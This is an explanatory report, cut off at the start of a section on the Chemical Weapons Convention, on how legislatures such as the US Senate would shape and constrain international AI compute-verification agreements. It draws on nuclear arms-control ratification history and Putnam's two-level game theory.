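# How domestic legislatures would constrain international AI verification agreements

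## What an AI verification agreement asks of a state, and where legislatures come in

Under an AI verification agreement, states limit how they train or use advanced artificial intelligence (AI), or open that work to monitoring, and let others check that they comply, which is called verification. As of December 2026 no such agreement exists, though researchers have drafted several and governments have taken smaller steps. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, wants the group's members to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI. One of its four aims, according to the British Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that independent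 experts can check how developers manage risks. The office did not say who would appoint those experts or what they could insist on seeing.

Governments negotiate agreements like these but can seldom carry them out alone. Companies own most of the chips and models, and a government usually needs a law before it can send foreign inspectors into a company's buildings. In most democracies a legislature passes that law and approves the funding, and for many treaties it must consent before the state is bound. Legislatures have used these powers on nuclear and chemical inspections for decades.

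### Why states would want checks

Two rival states may both be safer if neither builds a certain kind of dangerous AI. But each fears holding back while the other goes ahead, and if neither can see what the other is doing, both have reason to build it, even though both would end up worse off. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Verification can expose a violation in time for others to respond, and the prospect of exposure discourages cheating. It also gives a state that is complying a way to prove it.

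The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. But states would not conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. Harack and colleagues expect AI to resemble the chemical case, because a state that cheated could gain a great deal.

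*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of them at the RAND research institute, 2025) notes that US legislators from both parties have opposed AI safety proposals, sometimes arguing that strict rules would cede ground to China. This suggests that reliable checks on China would answer an objection legislators already raise.

However, measures that let an inspector confirm compliance may also reveal secrets, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security trade-off. It helped to keep a verification protocol out of the Biological Weapons Convention, because effective checks would have extended to civilian biotechnology firms and their trade secrets. They think AI inspections could be easier, because a person walking through a data centre sees the layout, machines and cabling but learns little that is sensitive. The secrets are in the computations,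 which visitors can't see, so digital checks will probably be harder to negotiate.

### The measures researchers propose

Most proposals start from compute, which means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the calculations done on those chips. Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects and few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing them. Compute verification means checking how many AI chips a state has, where they are and what they do. Model verification means checking an AI model's properties, tests or use.

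Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found much the same measures in all of them. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include satellites. The table also draws on Baker and colleagues and on Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Technical authors mostly don't discuss the law, so the needs in the right-hand column are inferred from how each measure works.

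| Measure | How it works | What it needs from domestic law |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | States tell each other about serious AI accidents or misuse. | A duty on companies to report, limits on what the government may pass abroad, fines for silence |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Analysts look for large data centres by their buildings, cooling equipment and electricity use. | Nothing for satellites; for power records, a duty on utilities to hand them over |
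| Chip registries and location checks | Owners declare where their chips are. Some chips could also confirm their rough position from the time a signal takes to reach known servers. | Duties to register chips and report sales, export licences tied to both, penalties for false entries |
| Data-centre inspections | Inspectors count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. | A right to enter private property, rules on what inspectors may see, pay for inspectors, penalties for obstruction |
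| Devices on or beside chips | Functions inside the chip log its activity, or separate taps and sensors record network traffic and power use. | Power to order installation, money for it, export permission for devices and designs |
| Checks of workloads | Operators log their computing jobs and verifiers re-run a sample. | A duty to keep honest logs, protection for code and customers' data |
| Tests of models | Testers run agreed tests and confirm that the model under test is the one in use. | A duty to submit models, protection against theft, power to delay a release |
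| Whistleblowing and interviews | Staff report violations or answer inspectors' questions. | Protection from dismissal and prosecution, exceptions to secrecy duties |

States can look for data centres by satellite without anyone's consent, but the images reveal little. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, but may miss smaller ones. Even clear images of a large data centre don't show what its chips are computing.

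Checks of workloads are meant to fill that gap. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator keeps a record of everything its chips do. Verifiers re-run part of the record in a data centre that both sides trust, compare the results, and add up the chip time accounted for. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the checked records account for 7 million of them, and a forbidden training run would take 1 million, the remaining 200,000 are too few to hide it. Five such data centres could hide it together, though, and developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites. An agreement may therefore have to cover fairly small data centres too, in which case the law would have to give verifiers access to more owners' property.

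The trusted data centre is a separate difficulty, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. Harack and colleagues propose that the parties build and guard it together. The state under inspection would first produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes what the data was without revealing it. The state could later feed the real data into the shared data centre, where a program would confirm that it matches the commitment, test it against the rules and release only the result.

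Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and build monitoring devices that sit beside chips in as little as several months of concentrated work. New functions inside chips would take years to spread through the world's stock, and a rival would struggle to confirm that they had no hidden purpose. The science of testing models is also young. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart work, wrote in its 2026 *Summary* of their paper that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

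*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections by people as deployable today, though labour-intensive and unable to give continuous coverage. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. This trade-off is awkward for a legislature. The measures that protect secrets best need years of engineering, so an early agreement would rely on those that put foreign officials inside private buildings.

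### What domestic law has to supply

A treaty binds the state that joins it, but a company that owns a data centre is not a party. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, acknowledges that most data centres are private commercial facilities. If an owner refuses entry, the government needs a legal power to overrule the refusal, and how much power it needs depends on the verification measure. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as invasive and remote video inspection as relatively invasive, and then only during equipment installation. A legislature might therefore accept remote video inspection even if it were unwilling to admit foreign inspectors.

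Trade secrets need separate protection. A model's weights, the numbers set during training that make the model work, are worth stealing, and a cloud provider's logs may expose its customers' business as well as its own. Companies will want a law that specifies what inspectors may copy, who stores the copies and who pays if they leak.

Inspectors, sensors and a jointly built data centre all cost money, and most of the cost recurs. Harack and colleagues treat who bears the financial and legal costs as one of the political choices negotiators must make. A government can put these costs on companies through regulation or on taxpayers through the budget, and legislators will probably have a say either way.

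Export law could both hinder and help a verification agreement. Each state would want to examine the other's monitoring devices before trusting them, so designs and hardware would have to cross borders, and export controls may cover some of both. Those controls can also help, because a government that already tracks the chips it exports has begun a registry. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* presents such tracking as a trial run for the checks an international agreement would need.

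A state's promise that its companies will comply is worth little without penalties. Even incident notices, the lightest measure in the table, usually require a statute. Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill shows how a statute can require such notices, though it concerns cyberattacks on essential services and has no link to any AI treaty. The Prime Minister's Office says the bill will bring data centres within the rules, require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, and set tougher fines for firms that cut corners.

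The technical reports mostly take political consent as given. Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will, while Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Harack and colleagues conclude that without political will, AI computations will stay largely unverifiable. Political scientists have a well-developed account of where political will comes from.

### Two tables and the win-set

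*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game that a leader plays at two tables. Foreign counterparts sit at one, and domestic party and parliamentary figures, government agencies and interest groups sit at the other. A leader who ignores the foreign table gets no deal, while ignoring the domestic one may mean losing office. Putnam uses the term "win-set" for all the agreements that would be approved at home in a straight yes-or-no vote. Two governments can conclude a lasting agreement only if it lies in both their win-sets.

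In a hypothetical example, states A and B are negotiating over data-centre checks, rated from 0 (no checks) to 10 (permanent foreign inspectors in every data centre). B will not trust a deal below 4. A's legislature has 100 seats and three parties. The Liberals (52 seats) would accept checks up to 8, the Centre (20 seats) up to 5, and the Nationalists (28 seats) up to 2.

If A needs a simple majority, Liberal votes are enough and the two states can settle anywhere from 4 to 8. If A needs two-thirds, the Liberals need the Centre's votes, and the range shrinks to between 4 and 5. If A needs three-quarters, the Nationalists must agree too, and nothing above 2 can pass. B won't accept less than 4, so the talks fail, even though 72 of A's 100 legislators would have voted for a deal at 5.

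The middle case shows that a tight constraint at home can strengthen a negotiator, a less obvious point that Putnam credits to the economist Thomas Schelling. Under the two-thirds rule, A's negotiator can refuse a demand for 7 and truthfully say that the legislature would reject it. If B wants a deal, it must lower its demand. American diplomats used this argument in the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, when the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that any treaty would have to be acceptable to at least 67 senators. The constraint helps the negotiator only while the win-sets still overlap.

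Opposition can also come from both directions. Putnam recalls that some Americans rejected the Versailles Treaty of 1919 as too harsh on the defeated powers and others as too lenient. An AI agreement could easily face the same split, with some legislators objecting that inspectors would see too much at home and others that they would see too little abroad. If the Liberals in the example also refused anything below 5, for fear that B would cheat, only a deal at exactly 5 could win two-thirds.

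Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks an agreement because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it signs in good faith but cannot get its own side to approve. The smaller the win-set, the greater the risk of involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress did not approve the change. Other governments remember such cases, and Putnam thinks the American separation of powers makes potential partners warier.

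Legislators compare a treaty with having no treaty, so the less they fear having none, the fewer agreements they will accept. A serious AI accident could widen the range of agreements they would accept, which Putnam calls the win-set, even if the proposed terms stayed the same. Putnam also uses "ratification" to cover the approval of anyone whose cooperation an agreement needs, not only parliaments, and his examples include the Japanese military's part in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. In an AI agreement, that could mean the companies that run the data centres, or an army that will not disclose where its chips are.

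### The four points at which a legislature acts

Inspections go on for years, and a legislature can approve, narrow, review or suspend them, whereas Putnam's model centers on a single vote on a finished text.

Approval often takes both a vote on the treaty and a domestic law to carry it out. In the United States, a treaty needs the advice and consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 senators can always block it, and Senate leaders can also leave it without a vote. Many states then need implementing legislation to make the treaty's duties enforceable at home. A state that ratifies without passing such a law may owe its partners inspections that it has no power to carry out.

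Legislators can narrow an agreement by approving it with conditions. In Putnam's strict version, any change to the text counts as a rejection unless the other parties accept it, but he admits that reservations, the statements some states attach when they ratify, loosen this rule. An implementing law can narrow an agreement even less visibly. If it exempts military data centres or bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country, the state remains a member in good standing while its partners learn less than they negotiated for.

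Legislatures review agreements through budgets, hearings, compulsory reports and laws that expire unless renewed. AI agreements would probably face more of this review than nuclear ones have. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the compute needed for dangerous capabilities to fall over time, which would force the parties to lower the threshold above which they monitor chips. Each lowering of the threshold would bring in smaller data centres and new owners, raise the cost of enforcement and give opponents another chance to renegotiate the agreement.

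Suspending stops the checks, whether or not the state formally leaves the agreement. How much damage this does depends on the measure. Satellites keep taking pictures, but a chip registry becomes unreliable, because the method that Scher and Thiergart describe locates the chips once and then relies on cameras or on-chip checks to show that they have stayed under watch. After a break, inspectors would have to count the chips again, and even a full count would not show what the chips had been doing during the break.

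## How the US Senate approves or blocks verification treaties

The drafters of the US Constitution adopted the two-thirds rule for treaties in 1787. They had a precedent in the Continental Congress, whose treaties took effect once nine of the thirteen states had approved them, according to the U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent*. Most US agreements with other countries now avoid the Senate vote, but arms control has been an exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) describes it as the only political-military field in which presidents still worked mainly through treaties. The nuclear treaties are therefore the best guide to how senators treat agreements that depend on inspection.

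### From signature to ratification

The president first sends the treaty to the Senate and has no deadline for doing so. *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (Kelley and Pevehouse, 2015) covers 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed. Presidents had sent 320 of them to the Senate, after 1.8 years on average and 43 years in the slowest case. Some treaties waited even though the president favored them. As a senator, Barack Obama joined a letter urging President George W. Bush to submit a treaty on tobacco control. Six years into Obama's own presidency, it was still at the State Department.

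Once submitted, the treaty goes to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the committee can report the treaty to the full Senate with a favourable recommendation, an unfavourable one or none, or it can do nothing. An unpassed bill dies when a Congress ends, every two years, but a treaty remains pending until the Senate disposes of it. If the committee has reported a treaty and the full Senate hasn't finished with it when the Congress ends, the treaty returns to the committee, which must report it again. A committee chair who opposes a treaty can therefore block it by not acting on it.

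The majority leader usually decides when the full Senate takes up a treaty. Senators may first amend the text, though they often agree to skip this stage. They then debate a resolution of ratification, which gives the Senate's advice and consent. They can attach reservations, declarations and understandings to it. Each of these needs only a simple majority, while the resolution needs two-thirds. So 51 senators can add a condition that the other country will refuse, even when 67 would have approved the treaty without it.

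The Senate's approval doesn't bring a treaty into force. The president still has to ratify it, normally by exchanging documents with the other parties. Arthur Rynearson, who drafted conditions for senators, points out that the president may decide not to. A president who thinks the Senate's conditions are too damaging can leave the treaty unratified.

### What two-thirds means in practice

Approval requires two-thirds of the senators who vote, so opponents sometimes need fewer than 34 votes to block a treaty. If 97 senators vote, 65 can approve it and 33 can block it. A doubtful senator can therefore help a treaty slightly by staying away, since an absence can reduce the number of votes needed.

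The Senate can reject a treaty even when a clear majority of senators support it. In December 2012, senators voted 61 to 38 for the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, five votes short of the two-thirds needed for approval.

Open defeats like that are unusual. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2001 study, the Senate has almost always preferred to avoid votes that might embarrass American negotiators and make the country look divided. Formally dropping a treaty is also hard, because a motion to postpone it indefinitely also needs a two-thirds vote, so treaties with no chance of approval accumulate. The Senate has occasionally returned a batch to the president. The precedents published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office list returns in 1937, 1947 and 1952, including some treaties from as early as 1910.

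Kelley and Pevehouse argue that a handful of senators, far fewer than the 34 needed to vote a treaty down, can stop it by threatening to use up days of debate. The Senate can vote to cut off debate, but that also takes time, and its leaders would rather spend the time on domestic bills that voters notice. Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican who supported many treaties, complained in 2009 that the leaders of both parties reasoned this way. President Clinton submitted the Law of the Sea Convention in 1994, and at times more than two-thirds of senators supported it, but the full Senate has not voted on it.

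About three-quarters of the treaties in Kelley and Pevehouse's sample eventually completed the process, but the more recent record looks worse. The political scientist Jeffrey Peake studied the agreements of the George W. Bush and Obama administrations and found that most treaties sent to the Senate languished without a committee or floor vote, according to Roll Call's *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most* (2022).

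The table lists the main nuclear treaties from 1974 to 2010 that raised verification questions in the Senate. SALT II, START I and New START limited long-range nuclear weapons, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a class of missiles, and the two test bans restricted nuclear explosions.

| Treaty | Signed by | Senate vote | Votes needed | How the parties would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
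| Threshold Test Ban, original terms | Nixon, 1974 | None | – | Distant seismic stations, exchange of test data |
| SALT II | Carter, 1979 | None | – | Satellites and other remote monitoring |
| INF Treaty | Reagan, 1987 | 93 to 5, May 1988 | 66 | Resident inspectors, short-notice inspections |
| Threshold Test Ban, new protocol | George H. W. Bush, 1990 | 98 to 0, September 1990 | 66 | Seismic stations, on-site measurement and inspection |
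| START I | George H. W. Bush, 1991 | 93 to 6, October 1992 | 66 | Inspections, notifications, missile-test data |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | Clinton, 1996 | 48 to 51, October 1999 | 66 | Global sensor network, inspections on request |
| New START | Obama, 2010 | 71 to 26, December 2010 | 65 | Inspections, data exchange |

### The Threshold Test Ban, 1974 to 1990

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty comes closest to an experiment on verification, because its central rule stayed the same for sixteen years while the means of checking compliance changed. It barred underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in July 1974 after five weeks of talks in Moscow.

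Each side was to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, often recorded thousands of kilometres away. Edward Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, explains in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that this was difficult because a given explosion sends out a stronger signal from hard rock than from soft, so analysts need to know the geology to estimate the yield from the signal. The negotiators therefore agreed that each side would hand over the yields and locations of some past tests, with details of the surrounding rock, but only when the two governments exchanged their ratification documents.

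This timing helped to sink the treaty. Stories that the Soviets were cheating began to appear, mostly leaked to conservative newspaper columnists. American scientists couldn't refute them, because the measurements were consistent with yields on either side of 150 kilotons. The dispute gave senators a reason not to approve the treaty, but the data that might have settled it would arrive only after they had approved.

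Some of the suspicion came from how the Americans estimated yields. The rock at the Soviet test site was harder than in Nevada and absorbed less of the blast. British seismologists corrected for the difference better and got lower yields for the same tests, but the Americans took years to accept that the British were right. Writing after the Soviet collapse, Ifft still found it unclear whether the Soviets had ever exceeded the limit, or how often the United States had done so by accident. The negotiators had expected accidents, and had told the Senate that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would call for consultation but would not count as violations.

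In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to observe the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's yield limit while they waited for ratification, so they followed the restriction without having any of the treaty's verification rights. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) attributes the Senate's inaction to the executive branch as much as to senators, since successive administrations had judged remote monitoring too weak to verify compliance with high confidence.

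The way out came in 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing for a complete end to testing. Ronald Reagan offered to negotiate towards that in steps if the Soviets would first help to fix the verification of the existing treaties. The Foreign Relations Committee reported the treaty favourably in February 1987, with a reservation and a declaration attached, but the full Senate did not act on it. The calendar of the U.S. Senate (1988) still listed it in May of the following year. Meanwhile the two governments' negotiators in Geneva wrote a new verification protocol, which allowed much closer checks:

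- Each side had to announce its tests in advance.
- For tests above 35 kilotons, the other side could send inspectors to the site.
- For tests above 50 kilotons, it could also measure the explosion from close by and use seismic stations inside the testing country.

The close measurement used a cable in a hole drilled near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed of the crushing gave the speed of the wave, which so near an explosion depends on the yield. The estimate therefore no longer relied on guesses about thousands of kilometres of rock. Both sides tried the method before committing to it. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan the next month.

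After George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed the protocol in June 1990, the Intelligence Committee concluded that American capabilities and the new rights were together sufficient. It had been gathering evidence for more than two years, and had asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff how much Soviet evasion would matter militarily. The committee accepted that the Soviets could exceed 150 kilotons slightly without the United States being sure of it, but exceeding the limit by a significant amount would take a long, costly and risky effort. To disguise a 300-kiloton test, for instance, they might dig a huge cavity to muffle it, which would take years and hundreds of millions of dollars.

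Its doubts were mostly about the domestic risks and expense of inspections. Soviet inspectors might spy on American weapons work. Agencies had not fully assessed the risks at the Nevada site, and nobody had decided who would pay for implementation and counterintelligence.

On 25 September 1990 the Senate approved the companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions by 98 to 0, according to Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 562*. The test ban passed by the same margin, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*. Both came into force that December. The parties hardly used the monitoring rights they had long negotiated. Soviet monitors measured two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992, and the Americans measured no Soviet test under the treaty because Gorbachev had halted testing in 1991.

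The episode is strong evidence that verification can win votes, but other things had changed too. By 1990 the Cold War was ending and the Soviet government was far more open, which made the protocol possible and probably made senators less suspicious. The treaty's limit was also so high that exceeding 150 kilotons by a small, undetected amount would have given the Soviets little, so imperfect measurement was good enough.

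### INF and START I: inspection and large majorities

Before it approved the Threshold Test Ban, the Senate had already approved more intrusive checks in the INF Treaty, which required the two superpowers to destroy some 2,611 missiles. The vote on 27 May 1988 was 93 to 5, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 586*. The treaty was the first nuclear agreement between the superpowers that the Senate had approved since 1972. It allowed American inspectors to live beside a missile plant in Russia and Soviet inspectors to live beside one in Utah, and each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in the early years.

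The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* reports that the Senate's examination improved the agreement. Over five months, senators found flaws that the administration had missed. Near the end, the Armed Services and Intelligence committees raised questions that Secretary of State George Shultz had to return to Geneva to settle with the Soviet foreign minister. The Senate waited several days for the answers before its final debate, then rejected every proposal to change the treaty's text.

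Opponents of the INF Treaty also tried to use verification to stop it. Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, proposed that the president hold back the ratification documents until he could certify that Soviet reports about one missile, the SS-20, were accurate. But the inspectors who could have checked those reports would start work only after ratification. The Senate set the proposal aside by 81 to 13, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 572*. A senator could similarly demand proof that another state's chip declarations are complete before an AI agreement gives anyone the right to count the chips. Another amendment would have delayed the INF Treaty until the president certified that the Soviets were complying with SALT II, which the United States had never ratified. The Senate set that aside too, by 89 to 8, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate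 > Vote 570*.

The Senate approved START I, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, on 1 October 1992 by 93 votes to 6, far short of the 34 opposing votes needed to block it (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress*, 1992). Protocols on inspection, notification and missile-test data were part of the treaty, so senators voted on verification together with the cuts. Four of the six opponents had also voted against the INF Treaty, which suggests that no amount of inspection would satisfy a small core of senators.

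### SALT II and New START: crises and calendars

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It capped both sides' long-range missiles and bombers, and each side would check the other mainly with its own satellites and listening posts. The Iranian revolution had just deprived the United States of posts in northern Iran that tracked Soviet missile tests, and Senator John Glenn, a Democrat, made verification a central objection. The treaty might still have passed. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *Ratification Premium*, find that Carter came close to winning the votes by promising more defence spending. Then a series of crises, ending with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, changed senators' view of the Soviet Union in a way that better monitoring could not have reversed. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and senators never voted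 on it.

New START, which Obama signed with Russia in April 2010, had a real chance of Senate approval but little room for error. The right to inspect had lapsed when its predecessor, START I, expired in December 2009, so supporters could argue that every month of delay left the United States without inspectors in Russia. But disagreements over missile defence and verification had slowed the negotiations, and before the signing the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, was warning that the Senate was bitterly divided.

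*Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) stresses the timing of the New START vote. Obama held it in December 2010, after the midterm elections and before the new senators took their seats, which gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to support the treaty. It passed 71 to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. With 97 senators voting, it needed 65 votes, and a full Senate would have required 67. Obama also had to promise large sums for modernising nuclear weapons.

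### A monitored treaty that lost

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions and has a more elaborate monitoring system than any earlier test ban. It provides for more than 300 stations and laboratories worldwide to detect shock waves in the ground, oceans and air and to sample the atmosphere for radioactive traces. A member country that suspects a test can also request an on-site inspection, which 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve. In October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 48 to 51, short of both a simple majority and the two-thirds required for approval.

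The treaty failed partly because of how it reached the floor. Clinton was the first leader to sign it, in September 1996, and submitted it a year later. According to the Arms Control Association, Helms, by then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, called it a low priority and refused to take it up until the committee had voted on two unrelated agreements. These were changes to a missile defence treaty and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, neither of which Clinton had yet submitted. The treaty stayed in committee for almost two years. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators pressed for action. Supporters had asked for hearings, but the Republican leadership offered a quick vote before they had gathered the votes to win. The Senate rejected the treaty 12 days after scheduling it. The Congressional Record shows that on the final day the majority leader, Trent Lott, gave up all but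 54 minutes of his side's remaining time.

In 1999, opponents repeated two objections from 1974. Ifft recalls that the United States had resisted a complete test ban then because of concerns about verification and about whether American weapons would stay reliable without testing. The monitoring system in 1999 was better than anything in the Threshold Test Ban, but a complete ban was harder to verify. Any undetected test would be a violation, however small, and opponents argued that very small tests could still be useful to a weapons programme. The Intelligence Committee had reasoned in 1990 that only large violations matter and that these are hard to hide, but that reasoning does not easily apply to a total ban.

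Verification does not address the second objection, because a senator who believes that American weapons need testing will oppose a ban even if the other side's compliance is certain. Some senators also thought the ban was one-sided. James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, complained that the United States would have to comply while its adversaries kept testing underground.

The treaty remained before the Senate after its defeat. Medalia (2002), in the Congressional Research Service brief *Nuclear Weapons*, notes that it moved to the Senate's executive calendar. When that Congress ended, it went back to the Foreign Relations Committee.

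### Does better verification win votes?

The Test Ban shows that strong verification isn't enough to win Senate approval, and it isn't always necessary either. In 2003 the Senate approved, with no votes against, a treaty with Russia on reducing nuclear warheads that George W. Bush had signed the year before. The treaty contained no verification rules of its own. START I's inspections were still running, so the two countries still had some information about each other's arsenals, but senators did not insist on anything more. The treaty also restricted the United States very little, so conservatives had little to object to.

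A rival explanation is the president's party. Republican presidents submitted the INF Treaty, START I and the new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban, and all three passed almost unopposed. Democratic presidents submitted SALT II and the Comprehensive Test Ban, which failed, and New START, which passed narrowly. A Republican president's hawkish reputation reassures sceptical senators, whereas a Democratic president has to win them over with concessions, usually in defence spending. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz call these extra concessions a ratification premium.

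Party doesn't explain everything either. The original Threshold Test Ban stalled under two Republican presidents, Nixon and Ford, because of doubts about Soviet compliance. In 1997 a Republican Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, with its intrusive inspections, at the request of a Democratic president. Most plausibly, good verification removes one objection, that the other side will cheat. When that is the main objection, as with the Threshold Test Ban, removing it can lead the Senate to approve a stalled treaty unanimously. It does little when senators dislike the restriction itself, distrust the president or want to punish the other country for something else.

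For AI, the form of the limit matters as well as the quality of the checks. An agreement that caps training runs at a high level of compute could tolerate some measurement error, as the 150-kiloton limit did, provided that a small excess brought little advantage. A ban on a kind of AI development would face the argument that defeated the Test Ban, that small undetected violations would still bring an advantage. And senators who think American companies must build the most powerful systems as fast as possible won't change their minds even if inspectors can count Chinese chips accurately.

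### Warnings before a treaty is signed

The Senate can also narrow the range of acceptable agreements before negotiators finish. In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to conclude a climate treaty, it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. The resolution advised the president not to sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set new limits on developed countries' emissions without also binding developing countries to new commitments in the same period. It had no legal force, but because 34 votes are enough to block a treaty, the vote showed that an agreement that failed these conditions had little chance of approval.

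The Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets only for developed countries. The Clinton administration signed it in November 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, which had already announced a condition for approval that the protocol did not meet. In Putnam's terms, the protocol lay outside the Senate's win-set, the range of agreements it would approve.

By Schelling's argument, the warning should have strengthened the American negotiators. It didn't help much in Kyoto, partly because governments had already agreed in Berlin in 1995 that these negotiations would set no new commitments for developing countries, and the other countries did not want to reopen the question. Kelley and Pevehouse add that the tactic becomes less effective over time, because foreign governments that have repeatedly seen the Senate delay or reject treaties may doubt that the United States will join regardless,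 and so stop making concessions to satisfy the Senate.

Earlier warnings had more influence. In 1972, after an interim agreement allowed the Soviets more missiles, Congress asked that future treaties not hold the United States to lower limits than the Soviet Union. SALT II set equal ceilings. In 1995 Helms and 26 co-sponsors introduced a resolution urging Clinton not to submit the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Clinton never submitted the convention, although 27 senators could not have blocked it on their own.

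An AI version of the Byrd-Hagel resolution would probably demand that China accept the same limits and inspections on the same schedule. It would help negotiators to learn of such a demand before the talks begin. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2001 study, presidents tend to show the Senate treaties only when the text is finished, which leaves it little choice except to accept or block the whole treaty. For important arms control talks, the Senate has instead appointed groups of senators to observe the negotiations.

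### What the statistical studies find

Each of these cases mixes verification, party, timing and world events. Statistical studies can separate some of these influences by comparing hundreds of treaties.

Ideology has the most consistent effect. Conservative senators are less likely to support arms control treaties, and in a 2003 study of Senate treaty votes, Auerswald and Maltzman found that conservatives were also more likely to add reservations. In *Treaty Politics and the Rise of Executive Agreements*, Krutz and Peake found that Senate rules let either a third of the members or the Foreign Relations Committee chair block a treaty, depending on how far their views are from the president's. They also found that conservative chairs delay consent.

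Kelley and Pevehouse confirmed the chair's influence in their own sample. They scored each chair from liberal to conservative by past votes. A chair one standard deviation more conservative than average lengthened the Senate's consideration of a treaty by nearly 40%. Presidents also took longer to submit treaties when the chair was conservative, presumably because they expected trouble. Helms's delay of the Test Ban was extreme but fits this pattern.

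Polarisation adds to the problem. *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making* (Peake, Krutz and Hughes, 2012) attributes Obama's limited use of treaties, even while Democrats controlled the Senate, to the growing distance between the parties, with New START as one of its case studies. A president whose party holds 55 or 60 seats still needs votes from the other side, and those votes have become harder to get.

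In Kelley and Pevehouse's model, multilateral arms control treaties took no longer than environmental ones once they had reached the Senate. Human rights treaties were the outlier, taking more than 15 years longer than environmental ones. But the sample leaves out treaties between two countries, such as INF, SALT II, both START treaties and the Threshold Test Ban. It also has no measure of how strict a treaty's verification is. The finding is therefore more relevant to an AI convention with many members than to a deal between the US and China.

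Kelley and Pevehouse's most useful result for AI is that treaties requiring Congress to pass legislation took about 40% longer to win consent, because they use up legislative time twice, once in the Senate and again in both houses. They also put this delay at six years, but that prediction is for a human rights treaty under a Republican president, so the percentage is the better guide. The timing of elections had a similar effect. The Senate approved an average of 8.5 multilateral treaties in presidential election years, when few domestic bills can pass, compared with 5.5 in midterm years and 4.2 in years without an election.

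Kelley and Pevehouse also found that the delay from implementing legislation grew as the president's party held more seats in Congress. They argue that a president with many allies in Congress can also pass major domestic laws, and prefers to use the time for those. An AI treaty with more than satellite checks would need implementing legislation, so it would face this delay. A president with a large majority might be able to pass the treaty and the statute together, but would also have the most other bills competing for time in Congress.

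## How legislatures limit inspections while approving them

Legislators who distrust an inspection agreement can approve it and still restrict what the inspectors may do. The US Congress did this with chemical inspections in 1997 and 1998, and with nuclear inspections between 2004 and 2006.

### Twenty-eight conditions on the chemical convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit sites that members have declared, including ordinary factories whose chemicals could also be used in weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not.

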